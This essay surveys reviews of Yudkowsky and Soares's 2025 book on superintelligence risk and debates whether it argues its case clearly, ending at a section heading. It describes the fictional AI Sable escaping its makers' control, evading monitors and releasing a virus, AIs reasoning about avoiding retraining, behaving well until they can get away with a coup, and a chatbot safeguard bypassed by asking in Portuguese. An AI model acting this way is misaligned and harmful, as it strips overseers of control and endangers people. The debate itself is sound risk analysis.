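# Reviews of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: does the book argue its case clearly?

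## The book, its online supplement and the argument under review

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a short popular book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill every human. They define superintelligence as an AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task. Little, Brown and Company published the book in the United States on 16 September 2025 with the subtitle *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. The Bodley Head published it in Britain two days later with the subtitle *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*. The book reached number seven on the New York Times list for combined print and e-book nonfiction and number eight for hardcover nonfiction.

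Reviewers disagreed about whether the authors are right and whether they set out their case well enough for a newcomer to judge it. Some who share a view on the danger of AI disagreed on the second question.

### The authors and their intended reader

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and has written about the dangers of smarter-than-human AI for more than twenty years. Soares, who worked at Microsoft and Google before joining the field, is MIRI's president. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky first set out to build a powerful AI and turned to safety when he realised how hard it could be to control. His warnings attracted some of the people who later built the leading AI companies. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was an avid reader, and Yudkowsky introduced two founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg,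 to their first major backer. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares look back on parts of this history with ambivalence or regret.

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the book for people who know nothing about the subject. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book* (2025), Soares, posting as So8res, described a concise text of about 60,000 words for a broad audience. He hoped public figures would start to discuss the issue openly instead of in hushed tones. In *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025), MIRI said it wanted everyone to talk about the issue, not only policymakers and technical people. It published discussion questions for reading groups and offered to look into supplying them with copies. MIRI said the world could take serious action if more people understood the situation. That plan depends on lay readers being able to follow the argument, so it is fair to test the book on its clarity.

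### Three parts and a website

In the introduction, "Hard Calls and Easy Calls", Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish predictions they can't make from those they claim they can. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt, for example, though nobody can calculate exactly how. They consider the arrival date of superintelligence a hard call and its effect on humanity an easy one. Lincoln Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, thinks this is a great starting point for a difficult topic. Quirk quibbles that the comparison with physics suggests the certainty of a natural law, when even Yudkowsky and Soares are probably less certain than that.

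Yudkowsky and Soares divide the rest into fourteen chapters in three parts. In Part One, "Nonhuman Minds", they argue that superintelligence would be lethal. Its six chapters cover the nature of intelligence, how companies make modern AIs and what such AIs would want, and end with "We'd Lose". Part Two, Chapters 7 to 9, is a fictional story in which an AI named Sable takes over the world. They present it as one possible route among many. According to a *Book review* on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, the story ends with factories and fusion plants multiplying until the oceans boil off as coolant. In Part Three, "Facing the Challenge", Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no current plan for controlling a superintelligence would work, and they call for a worldwide halt.

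Most chapters open with a parable. *AI Ethics*, a commentary from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, remarks on how often the book's authors resort to fairy tales, parables and science fiction to make their points.

A printed code at the end of each chapter links to the online supplement, which MIRI's communications team assembled. Each chapter has a web page that answers common questions and discusses at greater length background that the authors thought inessential to the book. In MIRI's *Resources for Introduction*, they advise against reading the supplement from end to end and say they meant the printed text to be enough by itself, with "the entire core argument" in it. Reviewers can judge the book by that aim, which it fails to meet if a step of the core argument appears only online, but not if a reply to some further objection does.

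A good deal of the authors' engagement with their critics is in the online supplement rather than the printed book. The book discusses whether machines can become smarter than humans and whether intelligence has a practical ceiling, and MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 1* leaves those questions to it. The book also covers an AI's motive for wiping people out, while MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 5* replies to a long list of hopes that a superintelligence might benefit humanity anyway. The book explains how an AI inside a computer could threaten anybody, but the difficulty of containing one is covered in MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 6*. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 11* contains a self-described "grab bag" of alignment ideas and reasons for optimism.

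Some of the online discussions go much deeper than a popular book could. MIRI's *The Road to Wanting* tries to explain why goal-directed behaviour arises at all. It begins with a thermostat that keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater for ever, because it cannot learn. The next example is a digger wasp, which checks its burrow before dragging in a cricket. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the check, the wasp fetched it back and checked the burrow again, and it did this forty times. A wasp in another colony took the cricket straight inside after two or three rounds. A beaver, with a far larger brain, can probably notice that one sort of twig keeps breaking and look for another. MIRI argues that each small gain in learning and planning is useful before the next one arrives, so any process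 that selects for success will tend to produce things that act as if they want something.

The supplement also includes a policy document, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in which MIRI's technical governance team sketches the kind of agreement that a halt would require.

### The argument in seven steps

Yudkowsky and Soares do not number their premises. The forecaster Peter Wildeford did it for them in a review, and Max Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, quotes the list in full. Harms works at MIRI and says that Wildeford laid out the book's central points nicely, which is some assurance that the authors' side accepts the reconstruction. With examples added, it goes like this:

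1. Superintelligence is possible, and someone will eventually build it. Machines have advantages over brains in speed and memory, and chess and Go programs did not stop at the level of the best human players but went far beyond it. A review in Lawfare adds a comparison with airplanes and rockets: they too once seemed unattainable, but physics permitted them, and no law of physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones.

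2. Engineers grow AIs and do not design them. A procedure called gradient descent adjusts billions of numbers inside the system, a little at a time, until its outputs score well, and nobody understands the mechanism that results. The authors compare those numbers to DNA, since a biologist can read a whole genome and still not know what kind of person it will produce.

3. Training does not fix an AI's goals. Alignment is the task of getting an AI to have goals that its makers, or people in general, would accept, and the authors hold that present methods cannot do it: an AI trained to be competent picks up goals as a side effect, and greater intelligence does not make those goals kinder. Their parallel is natural selection, which favoured whatever spread human genes and ended up with people who love ice cream and use birth control.

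4. Almost any goal makes power useful. Whatever an AI is after, it will get more of it with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. Humans use resources and might reach for the switch, so removing them serves the AI's goal even if it bears them no malice.

5. There is only one try. The first attempt to align a superintelligence must succeed, because nobody can undo a failure. Wildeford compares this to coaching a high-school student to secure a computer against the US National Security Agency at the first attempt. The authors have a comparison with space probes, which engineers cannot fetch back for repair.

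6. So extinction follows, with near certainty. Good intentions do not help, since a safety-minded Western company would be using the same methods as everyone else. The authors present this as a prediction about current or foreseeable methods, and leave room for a future science of alignment that could do better.

7. So stop. The authors want an immediate, verifiable, worldwide halt to large-scale AI development, with international treaties and with the necessary computer chips gathered in places that inspectors can monitor. They argue that a halt is feasible because no leader in China, Russia or the United States wants to die.

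For readers who hesitate to accept the seventh step, Wildeford adds a fallback proposal that governments should at least build the means to halt later if the evidence gets worse. The authors consider this worthwhile but insufficient.

They want a strict halt. In the book, they suggest requiring international monitoring for anyone who owns more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. Harms puts the price of eight such chips at over $200,000, so the rule would affect few private individuals. MIRI has since developed the idea into a proposed agreement of fifteen articles. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the current draft requires monitoring of any training run above 10²² arithmetic operations and prohibits training above 10²⁴ and post-training (the further training of an existing model) above 10²³.

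Wildeford derives the sixth step of the reconstruction from the second to the fifth "and maybe other reasons", so even a sympathetic reader who set out to list the premises was not sure of having them all. The list also has no separate entry for the claim that a superintelligence would win. Harms matches its first four steps to the book's first five chapters, which leaves out Chapter 6, "We'd Lose". The conclusion needs that claim, because an AI could want humanity out of the way but lack the means. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for it at some length, and they say that no one can predict the particular weapon, just as an Aztec warrior could not have foreseen a gun.

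### Fast, slow and sudden

Much of the argument among reviewers is about how AI would get from its present level to superintelligence. An intelligence explosion, or FOOM, is a feedback loop in which AIs improve AI faster and faster. A discontinuity is a sudden jump in ability between one AI system and those before it. Harms points out that an explosion can grow out of smooth progress, though people often confuse it with a discontinuity. *AI 2027*, a scenario of the near future, extrapolates a fairly predictable trend and still arrives at an intelligence explosion.

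Gradualism is probably the most natural reply to the one-try claim. It is the view that AI will improve in steps small enough for lessons from weaker systems to apply to stronger ones. If that is right, engineers will make many of their mistakes on AIs too weak to do much harm, and they will have years of practice before a dangerous one arrives.

The authors say that their case does not depend on how fast AI improves. MIRI's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* calls a rapid, self-improving takeoff decently likely, but says the argument requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans. It also says that smooth change does not guarantee tame results, and gives the example of nuclear fission, which depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces. If the average is 0.99, a million neutrons will dwindle to about 43 after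 a thousand generations. If it is 1.01, they will become about 21 billion. A little more uranium is enough to move the reaction from the first case to the second. Similarly, human brains are three or four times larger than those of chimpanzees and have much the same layout, but only humans have been to the Moon. MIRI acknowledges that it is guessing about whether AI has a threshold of this kind.

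MIRI answers gradualism in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, which refers readers to Chapter 10 of the book. The authors concede that researchers can learn a great deal from weak AIs, but say that an AI weak enough to study safely will differ in many critical ways from the first one strong enough to be a point of no return. They also say they deliberately kept Sable not far above human ability, so that the story would not depend on an intelligence explosion.

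Harms defends the one-try claim by comparing superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. Existing spacecraft and past missions would be relevant to deflecting it, but there would still be only one attempt, because a miss would kill everyone. This seems right as far as it goes, and it shows that a single attempt does not require a discontinuity. To show that the attempt would fail, the authors still need to explain how far practice on weaker systems would fall short.

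### Readable, complete, correct

A reviewer can judge separately whether a book like this one is readable, complete and correct. It is readable if a newcomer can follow it easily, complete if its authors state and defend every step that their conclusion needs, and correct if the conclusion is true. Reviews tend to blend these judgments, and words such as "clear" and "compelling" can refer to any of them.

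Clara Collier, reviewing the book for Asterisk in *More Was Possible*, finds it more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but less coherent, with premises that they do not fully explain. Her review therefore rates the book fairly well for readability and badly for completeness. It leaves open whether superintelligence would kill everyone, since people sometimes defend a true conclusion badly. The post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* is mainly about correctness. Its author thinks an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's argument that the chance of one is above 98 per cent.

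## Reviewers who found the case clearly put

Before the book came out, a newcomer had to read a great deal to understand Yudkowsky's argument. Much of his thinking about AI is scattered through a collection of essays called the Sequences. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the collection at 1.2 to 1.4 million words. The book is about a twentieth as long and requires no technical background.

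The book's admirers want reviewers to judge it by whether a newcomer finishes it knowing what a superintelligence is, why its makers might fail to control it and why everyone could die as a result. A short popular book can't answer every specialist. The academic James Miller, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the authors wrote in a style for the general public, not for LessWrong. Miller thinks this is good and that it explains some of the complaints.

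### The press

Several newspaper critics found the argument clear and alarming. David Shariatmadari, the Guardian's nonfiction books editor, called the book "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and said that anyone who cares about the future should read its arguments. Anjana Ahuja, choosing the best science books of 2025 for the same paper, found it "surprisingly readable and chillingly plausible" and said readers would finally understand the industry's talk of tokens and weights. Tom Whipple, science editor of The Times, thought it sometimes read like a thriller. He found its claims credible and hoped they were wrong, but could see no way to avoid the outcome. In the San Francisco Chronicle, Kevin Canfield recommended the book and called its arguments powerful.

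These reviews are decent evidence that the book is readable, since critics for general newspapers have to notice when an author is hard to follow. They are weaker evidence that complete beginners would understand it, because Whipple and Ahuja write about science for a living.

Other critics enjoyed the book but rejected its conclusion. Jacob Aron, in New Scientist, called it "extremely readable" but its argument "fatally flawed". He would rather see the effort go into problems such as climate change. Mowshowitz, in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, complains that Aron never explains the flaw, apart from disputing what "wanting" means. Yudkowsky and Soares use the word to describe behaviour. In their sense, a chess program "wants" to win because it keeps finding winning moves, whatever happens inside it.

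Ian Leslie, in the Observer, praised the authors' "clarity, verve, and barely suppressed glee" and found the book a lot of fun. He doubted both that superintelligence is imminent and that it would be likely to wipe out humanity if it arrived. Only the second doubt challenges the book's main claim, since the authors say they can't predict when superintelligence will arrive.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, reviewed the book for the Times Literary Supplement. He thought the authors argued thoughtfully and entertainingly, but called the book "deeply flawed". He still accepts much of it, agreeing that nobody has solved alignment, that solving it will be very hard, that superintelligence might come fairly soon and that governments should worry more than they do. He objects mainly to the authors' certainty. In a post on his blog, *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, he sums up his advice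 as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss."

The table compares these reviews with three others. Transformer's reviewer shares the authors' alarm but found the book a chore. Stephen Marche in the New York Times and Adam Becker in the Atlantic disliked both the writing and the argument.

| Review | Found it readable? | Persuaded? |
|---|---|---|
| Shariatmadari, Guardian | Yes | Largely |
| Ahuja, Guardian | Yes | Found it plausible |
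| Whipple, The Times | Yes | Yes, reluctantly |
| Canfield, San Francisco Chronicle | Recommended it | Found the arguments powerful |
| Aron, New Scientist | Yes | No |
| Leslie, Observer | Yes | No |
| Marcus, Times Literary Supplement | Yes | In part |
| Transformer | No | Shares the alarm |
| Marche, New York Times; Becker, Atlantic | No | No |

Critics who liked the book's prose disagreed about its conclusion, and Transformer's reviewer accepted its warning but did not like the prose. Praise for the writing is therefore not a reliable sign of whether a critic believed the argument.

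### Reviewers who already knew the argument

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and has made grants for AI work, says in *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that he is one of many people in AI safety who are unsure what to do and put the chance that AI turns catastrophically against humanity at "5 or 15 or 30 percent". He puts MIRI's figure at around 95 to 99 per cent. Despite that gap, he wrote what Mowshowitz calls a very positive review. Clara Collier notes in Asterisk that Alexander and Mowshowitz both recommend the book to general readers while being much less certain of its main premise.

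Alexander credits Yudkowsky and Soares with "new heights of unambivalence". As a grantmaker, he asked MIRI why he should fund it ahead of rivals with better connections, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". He describes two camps, each of which honestly holds its position and also thinks its message is better public relations. The incrementalists believe a moderate tone keeps academia, industry and government listening. MIRI believes the public is tired of hedged statements and might act if somebody put the case bluntly.

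Some of the praise for the book's clarity is probably praise for this bluntness, which makes the authors' views clear but doesn't explain the reasons for them. The philosopher William MacAskill thought poorly of several of the arguments but, according to Mowshowitz, commended the authors for saying plainly what they believe.

Alexander worried that the Sable story sounded like dramatic science fiction and relied too heavily on one technical advance, parallel scaling, which lets an AI spread its thinking over many chips at once. Mowshowitz was less critical of it. He pointed out that the authors make Sable work harder than a real superintelligence would need to, since people would probably put such a system in charge voluntarily.

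Mowshowitz, who covers AI on his own blog, is the warmest of these reviewers. He accepts the title with the word "probably" added. In his earlier round-up of reactions, he calls a 98 per cent chance of extinction extremely confident, though a lot less absurd than 2 per cent. He recommends the book especially to sceptics who know little about the subject. He also replies to a blogger called Nostream, who puts the risk at 10 to 20 per cent. Mowshowitz thinks the book's underlying arguments answer Nostream's objections well, but admits that someone who reads only the printed text may have trouble spotting some of the answers.

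Kelsey Piper agrees with about half of what the authors say and has argued with Yudkowsky about the other half for years. In her review for The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, she finds the authors "straightforwardly right" that humans could not contain or outwit a superintelligence, and she recommends the book to anyone who doubts that point. The authors support it by arguing that a modern army would easily beat one from the 1800s and that humans dominate other animals. Piper prefers an analogy from parenthood. A five-year-old with superglue all over their hands can't imagine how a parent works out what happened, because the child doesn't know which clues reveal it. She compares human plans to imprison a superintelligence to a crowd of five-year-olds planning a cookie raid.

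Piper also thinks the book shows convincingly that most of the things a superintelligence might do would kill people as a side effect. She was uncertain before she read it whether engineers could shape an AI's wants so that it spares humanity, and she was still uncertain afterwards. She considers the book very important but not very good, because she had to reconstruct half of its argument herself. She belongs only partly among the reviewers who found the case clear, since she could easily identify the premises the book states but complains that it leaves others unstated.

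These reviewers also disagree about which parts are well written. Piper finds the first few chapters "unusually poorly written" and the back half stronger, which she thinks is unfortunate because so few people finish books. The journalist Timothy Lee, who is sceptical of the central arguments, thought the book surprisingly well written and liked the first few chapters best. Mowshowitz records a similar split over the book's three parts. A reviewer named Ruthenis thought the third strong and the first two weak, while the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thought the reverse. This disagreement suggests that no one part of the book is plainly unintelligible.

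The strongest praise for the book as an introduction comes from Shlegeris, who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares and often finds their writing on AI annoying. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris (2025) calls the first two parts "the best available explanation of the basic case" for a general audience. He knows of nothing else for lay readers that is half as good, and he thought it a shocking oversight that nobody had written such a book earlier. He recommends skipping the third part, and because the book leaves out counterarguments he thinks crucial, he does not accept its thesis. He also admits that he is not very good at predicting how lay readers will respond. This limit applies to all four of these reviews, because people who have known an argument for years can say whether a book explains it accurately but can't easily tell how it reads to someone new to it.

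### Two semi-outsiders

Two LessWrong users who call themselves semi-outsiders are closer to the book's intended reader. One of them, dvd, who has a background in academic social science and national security, wrote *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*. Before reading the book, dvd thought extinction by AI was far-fetched and suspected AI executives of talking it up to make their products sound impressive. In the review, dvd calls the book "genuinely pleasant to read" and says the authors' sincerity helped, since their proposal would hurt the companies' profits. But dvd thought they had put easy reading ahead of precision, and often had to guess how literally to take an analogy.

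The book changed dvd's view of the risk but did not convince dvd. When asked in the comments for a number, dvd agreed to at least a 10 per cent chance of something very bad, meaning that more than half of humanity dies or suffers severely. dvd would also instantly press a magic pause button that had no side effects. This is a large shift for a reader who began by comparing the subject to asteroid strikes. But dvd could not think of anyone to recommend the book to, because it contains so little factual information about AI.

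The other reviewer wanted a simple, clear version of Yudkowsky's case and mostly got it. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* credits Yudkowsky and Soares with clearing up several misunderstandings and finds their argument coherent if one grants its premises. The reviewer isn't very confident in those premises, partly because Yudkowsky and Soares don't build or test modern AI systems themselves. The reviewer puts the risk at about one in five and will recommend the book.

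Both could set out the main argument afterwards, though dvd had to guess at parts of it. Both now take the danger more seriously, but neither accepts the conclusion. Two people are a tiny sample, and these two aren't typical readers, since both already knew LessWrong and dvd picked the book up because of Alexander's review.

### Do readers restate the argument alike?

If the book argues its case clearly, careful readers should find the same argument in it, whether or not they agree. Not every reviewer was careful. In *Links For October 2025*, Alexander found something useful in all the reviews except the one in the New York Times, which says the book fails to define "superintelligence" when it does so on page 4. Marcus's review is a fairer test, because he knows AI well and even Mowshowitz, who disputes much of the review, thought it was quite good.

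Marcus reduces the book to three premises:

1. Superintelligence will inevitably come, and it will be smarter than people.
2. Any AI smarter than any human "will inevitably seek to eliminate all humans".
3. Humans can do nothing to stop the threat except not build superintelligence.

Mowshowitz quotes this list and rewrites it. In his version, superintelligence is a real possibility that could come soon. If people build it with anything like current techniques, it will pursue some goal and rearrange the world's atoms to serve that goal, probably leaving no humans alive. By then it will be too late to correct a mistake, so for now nobody should build it.

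The difference over motive matters most, because Marcus's rebuttal depends on it. He points out that existing AIs have shown no malice. This would count against a prediction that AI will hate people, but the book predicts that it will be indifferent to them. Today's systems may have left people alone only because they lack the power to change much of the world. Mowshowitz compares a superintelligence to humans, who destroy many things they have nothing against, or even like, when those things are in the way.

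Marcus's phrase "seek to eliminate" has some basis in the book. The authors think a superintelligence might well kill people on purpose, to stop them from interfering, and Sable releases a virus that gives people cancer. dvd handles this better by describing two ways that wolves can disappear. Ranchers shoot them to protect cattle, without any ill will, and suburban developers destroy their habitat without thinking about them at all. Marcus's phrase describes the ranchers but not the developers.

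The Spanish reviewer and Piper both describe extinction as a side effect, so all five of these readers except Marcus agree about motive. Piper and Mowshowitz knew the argument long before the book came out, so the semi-outsiders are better evidence that a newcomer can learn this point from the text. Mowshowitz calls Marcus's reading a very common misinterpretation of both the problem and the authors, so some readers probably held it before they opened the book.

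The authors are partly to blame for other disagreements about what they claim. Marcus applies his second premise to any AI smarter than humans, while Mowshowitz limits it to AIs built with current techniques. The authors do state that limit, but Shlegeris complains that they also often state or imply the bolder claim without it. Mowshowitz's correction about the arrival of superintelligence may itself be wrong. Peter Wildeford's list of the book's premises, which Max Harms of MIRI approved, says that someone will eventually build superintelligence, which is closer to Marcus's "inevitably" than to Mowshowitz's "could happen soon". The Spanish reviewer understood the authors to expect it in the very near future, though they decline to give a date.

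Marcus also objects that the book strings together improbable events: the AIs decide to build biological weapons, they blackmail whoever stands in their way, everyone gives in and the authorities notice nothing. If a plan has five independent steps that must all succeed, and each has an even chance, it works about 3 per cent of the time. Mowshowitz replies that the book describes an AI with many routes to power and backups for the ones that fail. With five independent routes at the same odds, at least one works about 97 per cent of the time. He seems right about the story, but his reply covers only the takeover. The premises that lead up to it must still all be true, and the Spanish reviewer distrusts the book because it relies on a long chain of hypotheticals.

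One commenter noticed how often Mowshowitz told reviewers that the argument did not rely on a particular claim, and asked him for the minimal set of things it does rely on. That is a reasonable request, since the book is meant to contain the whole core argument. Readers who restate the steps correctly can still find gaps between them. For example, dvd set out the reasoning in five steps that Yudkowsky and Soares would probably recognise, but could not find their argument for assuming that an AI would want to survive.

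## Does the book leave out steps that its conclusion needs?

In Asterisk, Clara Collier complains of a larger gap than dvd did. She thinks the authors' conclusion requires AI to leap quickly from below human ability to far above it, and that they don't defend this assumption. She counts only two sentences about the leap, both in the introduction, although the authors spend whole chapters on the motives of a superintelligence.

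In Chapters 10 and 11, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that every current plan will fail because engineers can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Collier answers that engineers could learn from mistakes with weaker AIs, unless those AIs are so unlike a superintelligence that studying them is useless. She thinks that only a sudden jump would make them that different, and that recent progress has been fast but fairly predictable. Yudkowsky once expected AI to go from a village idiot's intelligence to Einstein's in almost no time, but Collier says it has already spent plenty of time in between. Mowshowitz, who disputes most of her review, agrees with her about this and calls it a major source of hope.

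### Does the argument need a sudden jump?

In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms of MIRI argues that the first four of the book's premises, as Peter Wildeford lists them, don't depend on how fast AI arrives. An AI that arrived slowly could still be opaque, have goals that nobody chose and have a use for power.

The dispute is therefore about the fifth premise, that there is only one try. Harms compares gradualism to a role-playing game in which the player practises on weak enemies before meeting the strongest. Harms agrees that such practice helps, but argues that an AI that tries to take over and fails gives nobody experience of one that could succeed. On this view, present research is relevant but insufficient. Harms points out that the authors call researchers who study the inner workings of AIs "heroes", which would be odd if they thought nothing could be learned from the work.

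Clara Collier replied in the comments and withdrew part of her charge. She had settled on the most extreme of several wordings, that the book's argument needs an intelligence explosion, and she now agreed that this was inaccurate. She still held that the argument needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI with general human-level ability and earlier systems. She thinks there is a strong argument that gradual progress might save everyone, though she wasn't predicting that it would. In her view, the authors had to defeat that argument because they claim that no current plan can work.

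This narrower charge is harder to answer. Harms shows that AI could be very dangerous without a sudden jump, but Collier asks why failure is certain. The authors need to defend the claim that research will be insufficient as much as they would a claim that it is irrelevant.

### What changes overnight in the Sable story

Both sides cite the story of Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. The company leaves Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and in that time it works out how to escape Galvanic's control. Collier reads this as an AI waking up with new abilities and a new desire to get out. A commenter who knew the text well thought almost everything in her summary was wrong.

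| Event in the story | Collier's reading | The commenter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sable wants new skills and sees that it can change itself to get them | A new realisation | The book mentions models from 2024 that thought about how to avoid retraining |
| Sable finds a way around its training against escape | A new ability | It is new, but the text implies that earlier versions tried and failed |
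| Sable's thoughts become unreadable to its overseers | Sable invents a private language | Galvanic had already built it to reason in long lists of numbers |
| The technical cause | One breakthrough, parallel scaling | Three advances, much like those between real generations of models |

The commenter was right about the language, since Galvanic's engineers chose that way of reasoning. But another commenter pointed out that Collier could correct the mistake and keep her point. During the run, Sable develops a new way of thinking that makes it more capable and stops the monitoring tools from working. That is a sudden change, whoever designed the underlying system. The same commenter added that monitoring can fail without any jump in ability. For example, if a model starts to use sarcasm, an overseer that doesn't recognise sarcasm may not notice that the model's words have changed meaning.

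Rob Bensinger, who also works at MIRI, says the authors based the overnight run on the behaviour of o3, an OpenAI model that had recently attempted a set of reasoning puzzles called ARC-AGI. He says the field regularly advances by steps of that size. Both readings can be true, because an ordinary advance could have an extraordinary result if the safeguards were barely working beforehand.

The authors do expect safeguards to be that fragile. They write that an AI's "deep capabilities" will eventually defeat the "shallow tricks" used to restrain it. In one of their real examples, companies had trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese. Collier objects that once the authors have called the safeguards shallow and the abilities deep, the outcome follows from their choice of adjectives.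 She also asks why studying existing models wouldn't help to contain Sable, if its behaviour is only a stronger form of what those models do. The Portuguese example shows that a safeguard can fail in a situation its makers overlooked, but not that all safeguards must fail.

### One try, or certain failure?

It is easier to see what the two sides disagree about if the one-try claim is split into premises:

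1. At some point, an AI will be able to kill everyone despite all resistance.
2. If that AI has goals that lead it to do so, nobody can repair the mistake afterwards.
3. Until then, engineers can test their methods only on AIs that lack this ability.
4. Methods that pass those tests will fail on the AI that has it.

The first three premises imply that there is only one try. The fourth is needed to conclude that this try will fail, and it is the premise that gradualists dispute.

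Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work at the AI company Mechanize, make a more sweeping objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They quote a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between "before" and "after" the central difficulty. Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and after it, the AI would succeed if it tried. Barnett and his co-authors see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They say Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't wipe out humanity, and that AIs will pass through a similar middle range. They also argue that if people used genetic engineering to make each generation smarter, their descendants might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but there would be many chances to notice problems on the way. They add that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, watched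 what went wrong and fixed it.

Collier doubts that an AI becomes able to take over the world at any particular level of intelligence, because its ability to do so also depends on how people respond, perhaps with AIs of their own. Biologists told her they were extremely sceptical of AI-designed weapons like those in the book, which would probably need many slow experiments first.

These objections don't refute the first three premises. Even if AI improves gradually, there would still be a first AI that could defeat everybody, and nobody would have tested a method on such a system before. Microsoft's behaviour can't show what it would do if it had that power. But gradual progress does weaken the fourth premise. If AI improves in many small steps, the last AI that engineers can safely test will closely resemble the first dangerous one, and some earlier failures may be serious enough for engineers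 to learn a lot from them.

Bensinger has a good reply to this. Suppose a ruler hopes to prevent a coup by giving a general only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but on some day a coup becomes possible, and the general's good behaviour until then is poor evidence of what will happen next. This version of the gap requires no jump in ability, only a change in what the AI could get away with. It is a strong reason to distrust the tests, but it doesn't show that they must mislead, since the general may have been loyal all along. Harms says it is hard to tell whether the first dangerous superintelligence will be much like current models. Harms is right that this uncertainty doesn't change the number of tries, but it does affect how likely the try is to fail.

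The authors also make an argument that would work even if progress were gradual. They write that if Galvanic had had better monitoring and stopped the run, a less careful company would have pressed on. Engineers might then learn the right lessons and still lose the race to somebody who ignored them. This is plausible, but it is a forecast about how companies and governments will behave, and it makes failure likely rather than certain.

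### How much do the authors have to prove?

William MacAskill's short review on Twitter set off a similar argument. Mowshowitz reports that MacAskill accused the book of relying on a sudden jump in ability, and replies that the authors say very clearly that it doesn't. MacAskill's main complaint was that the book skips the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and a strong superintelligence. He hopes that people can align a fairly weak AI, use its help to align a slightly stronger one, and so on.

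Bensinger thinks this would fail because he expects any AI smart enough to do the research to also be smart enough to notice that its goals differ from ours. In his view, slower progress improves the odds only as driving off a 200-foot cliff is better than driving off a 2,000-foot one. He also thinks relying on progress to be gradual is a gamble. Paul Christiano, probably the researcher who did most to popularise the idea of gradual progress, still gave a sudden takeoff a 30 per cent chance in 2018.

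Bensinger also accused MacAskill of wanting governments to sit back while companies raced ahead, and of opposing government monitoring of computing power. MacAskill replied that he held neither view, and admitted that he had worded his sentence on monitoring poorly. He put the risk of takeover at perhaps 1 to 40 per cent and said the world should respond with every measure that helps, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He also questioned the word "insufficient", because future research might have help from human-level AIs and extra time gained through other precautions. He still saw no case for being confident that all of this would fall short and that only a worldwide halt would make a difference.

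Harms conceded to Collier that the book "fails to provide an argument that it's certain" that superintelligence would kill everyone. Harms also rejected the defense that the book's claim covers only today's alignment techniques. What matters is how good the techniques will be when somebody builds a superintelligence, and Harms doesn't think that is easy to predict. Harms hopes the book will persuade people that superintelligence is extremely dangerous and worth acting on, but would be surprised if it made a previously unsure reader as confident as Yudkowsky.

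If Yudkowsky and Soares need to show only grave danger, the gap matters much less. Mowshowitz makes this argument to Gary Marcus, who thinks an AI victory is possible but not inevitable. He says a large chance of losing is reason enough not to build the AI. This is a good argument against racing ahead, but it doesn't justify the book's low opinion of lesser measures. If the risk is 20 per cent and safety research could halve it, the research would be extremely valuable, with or without a halt. If the risk is 99 per cent and research could only bring it down to 98, a halt is almost the only thing worth pursuing. Yudkowsky and Soares reason as if the second case were true, so they need to show that disaster is close to certain.

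The blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated the risk by assigning probabilities to five ways humanity could escape it: 10 per cent that nobody ever builds such AIs, 70 per cent that ordinary training makes them safe enough, 70 per cent that better methods work if it doesn't, 60 per cent that people shut AI down after a near miss, and 20 per cent that a hostile superintelligence couldn't win anyway. The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 per cent, a level of risk he still called insane.

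Harms answered in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that this is what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability, especially if they overlook other possible routes to the same result. The same trick can make an event look likely. If humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, it has about a 63 per cent chance of dying out at some point.

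Harms also answered that the authors argue that everyone would die, not that readers should be more than 90 per cent sure of it, and that no single short book should make anyone certain about a wild and controversial subject. This is sensible advice to readers but a weak defence of the authors, who present their conclusion as an easy call. Wildeford, in the list that Harms praised, also wrote that extinction follows "with near certainty".

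Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reaches a verdict close to Collier's. The three questions are how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before a superintelligence arrives. Kraus can't find the authors' reason for expecting a clean break between AIs that are safe to study and the first one that isn't, and wonders whether they mean a threshold like the one between chimpanzee and human brains. On whether a misaligned AI would win, Kraus points out that people could have stopped Sable at the obstacles it overcomes, for instance with better security at Galvanic or in biology labs. But Kraus doesn't think the sceptics have won, because even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

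### Would a capable AI want anything?

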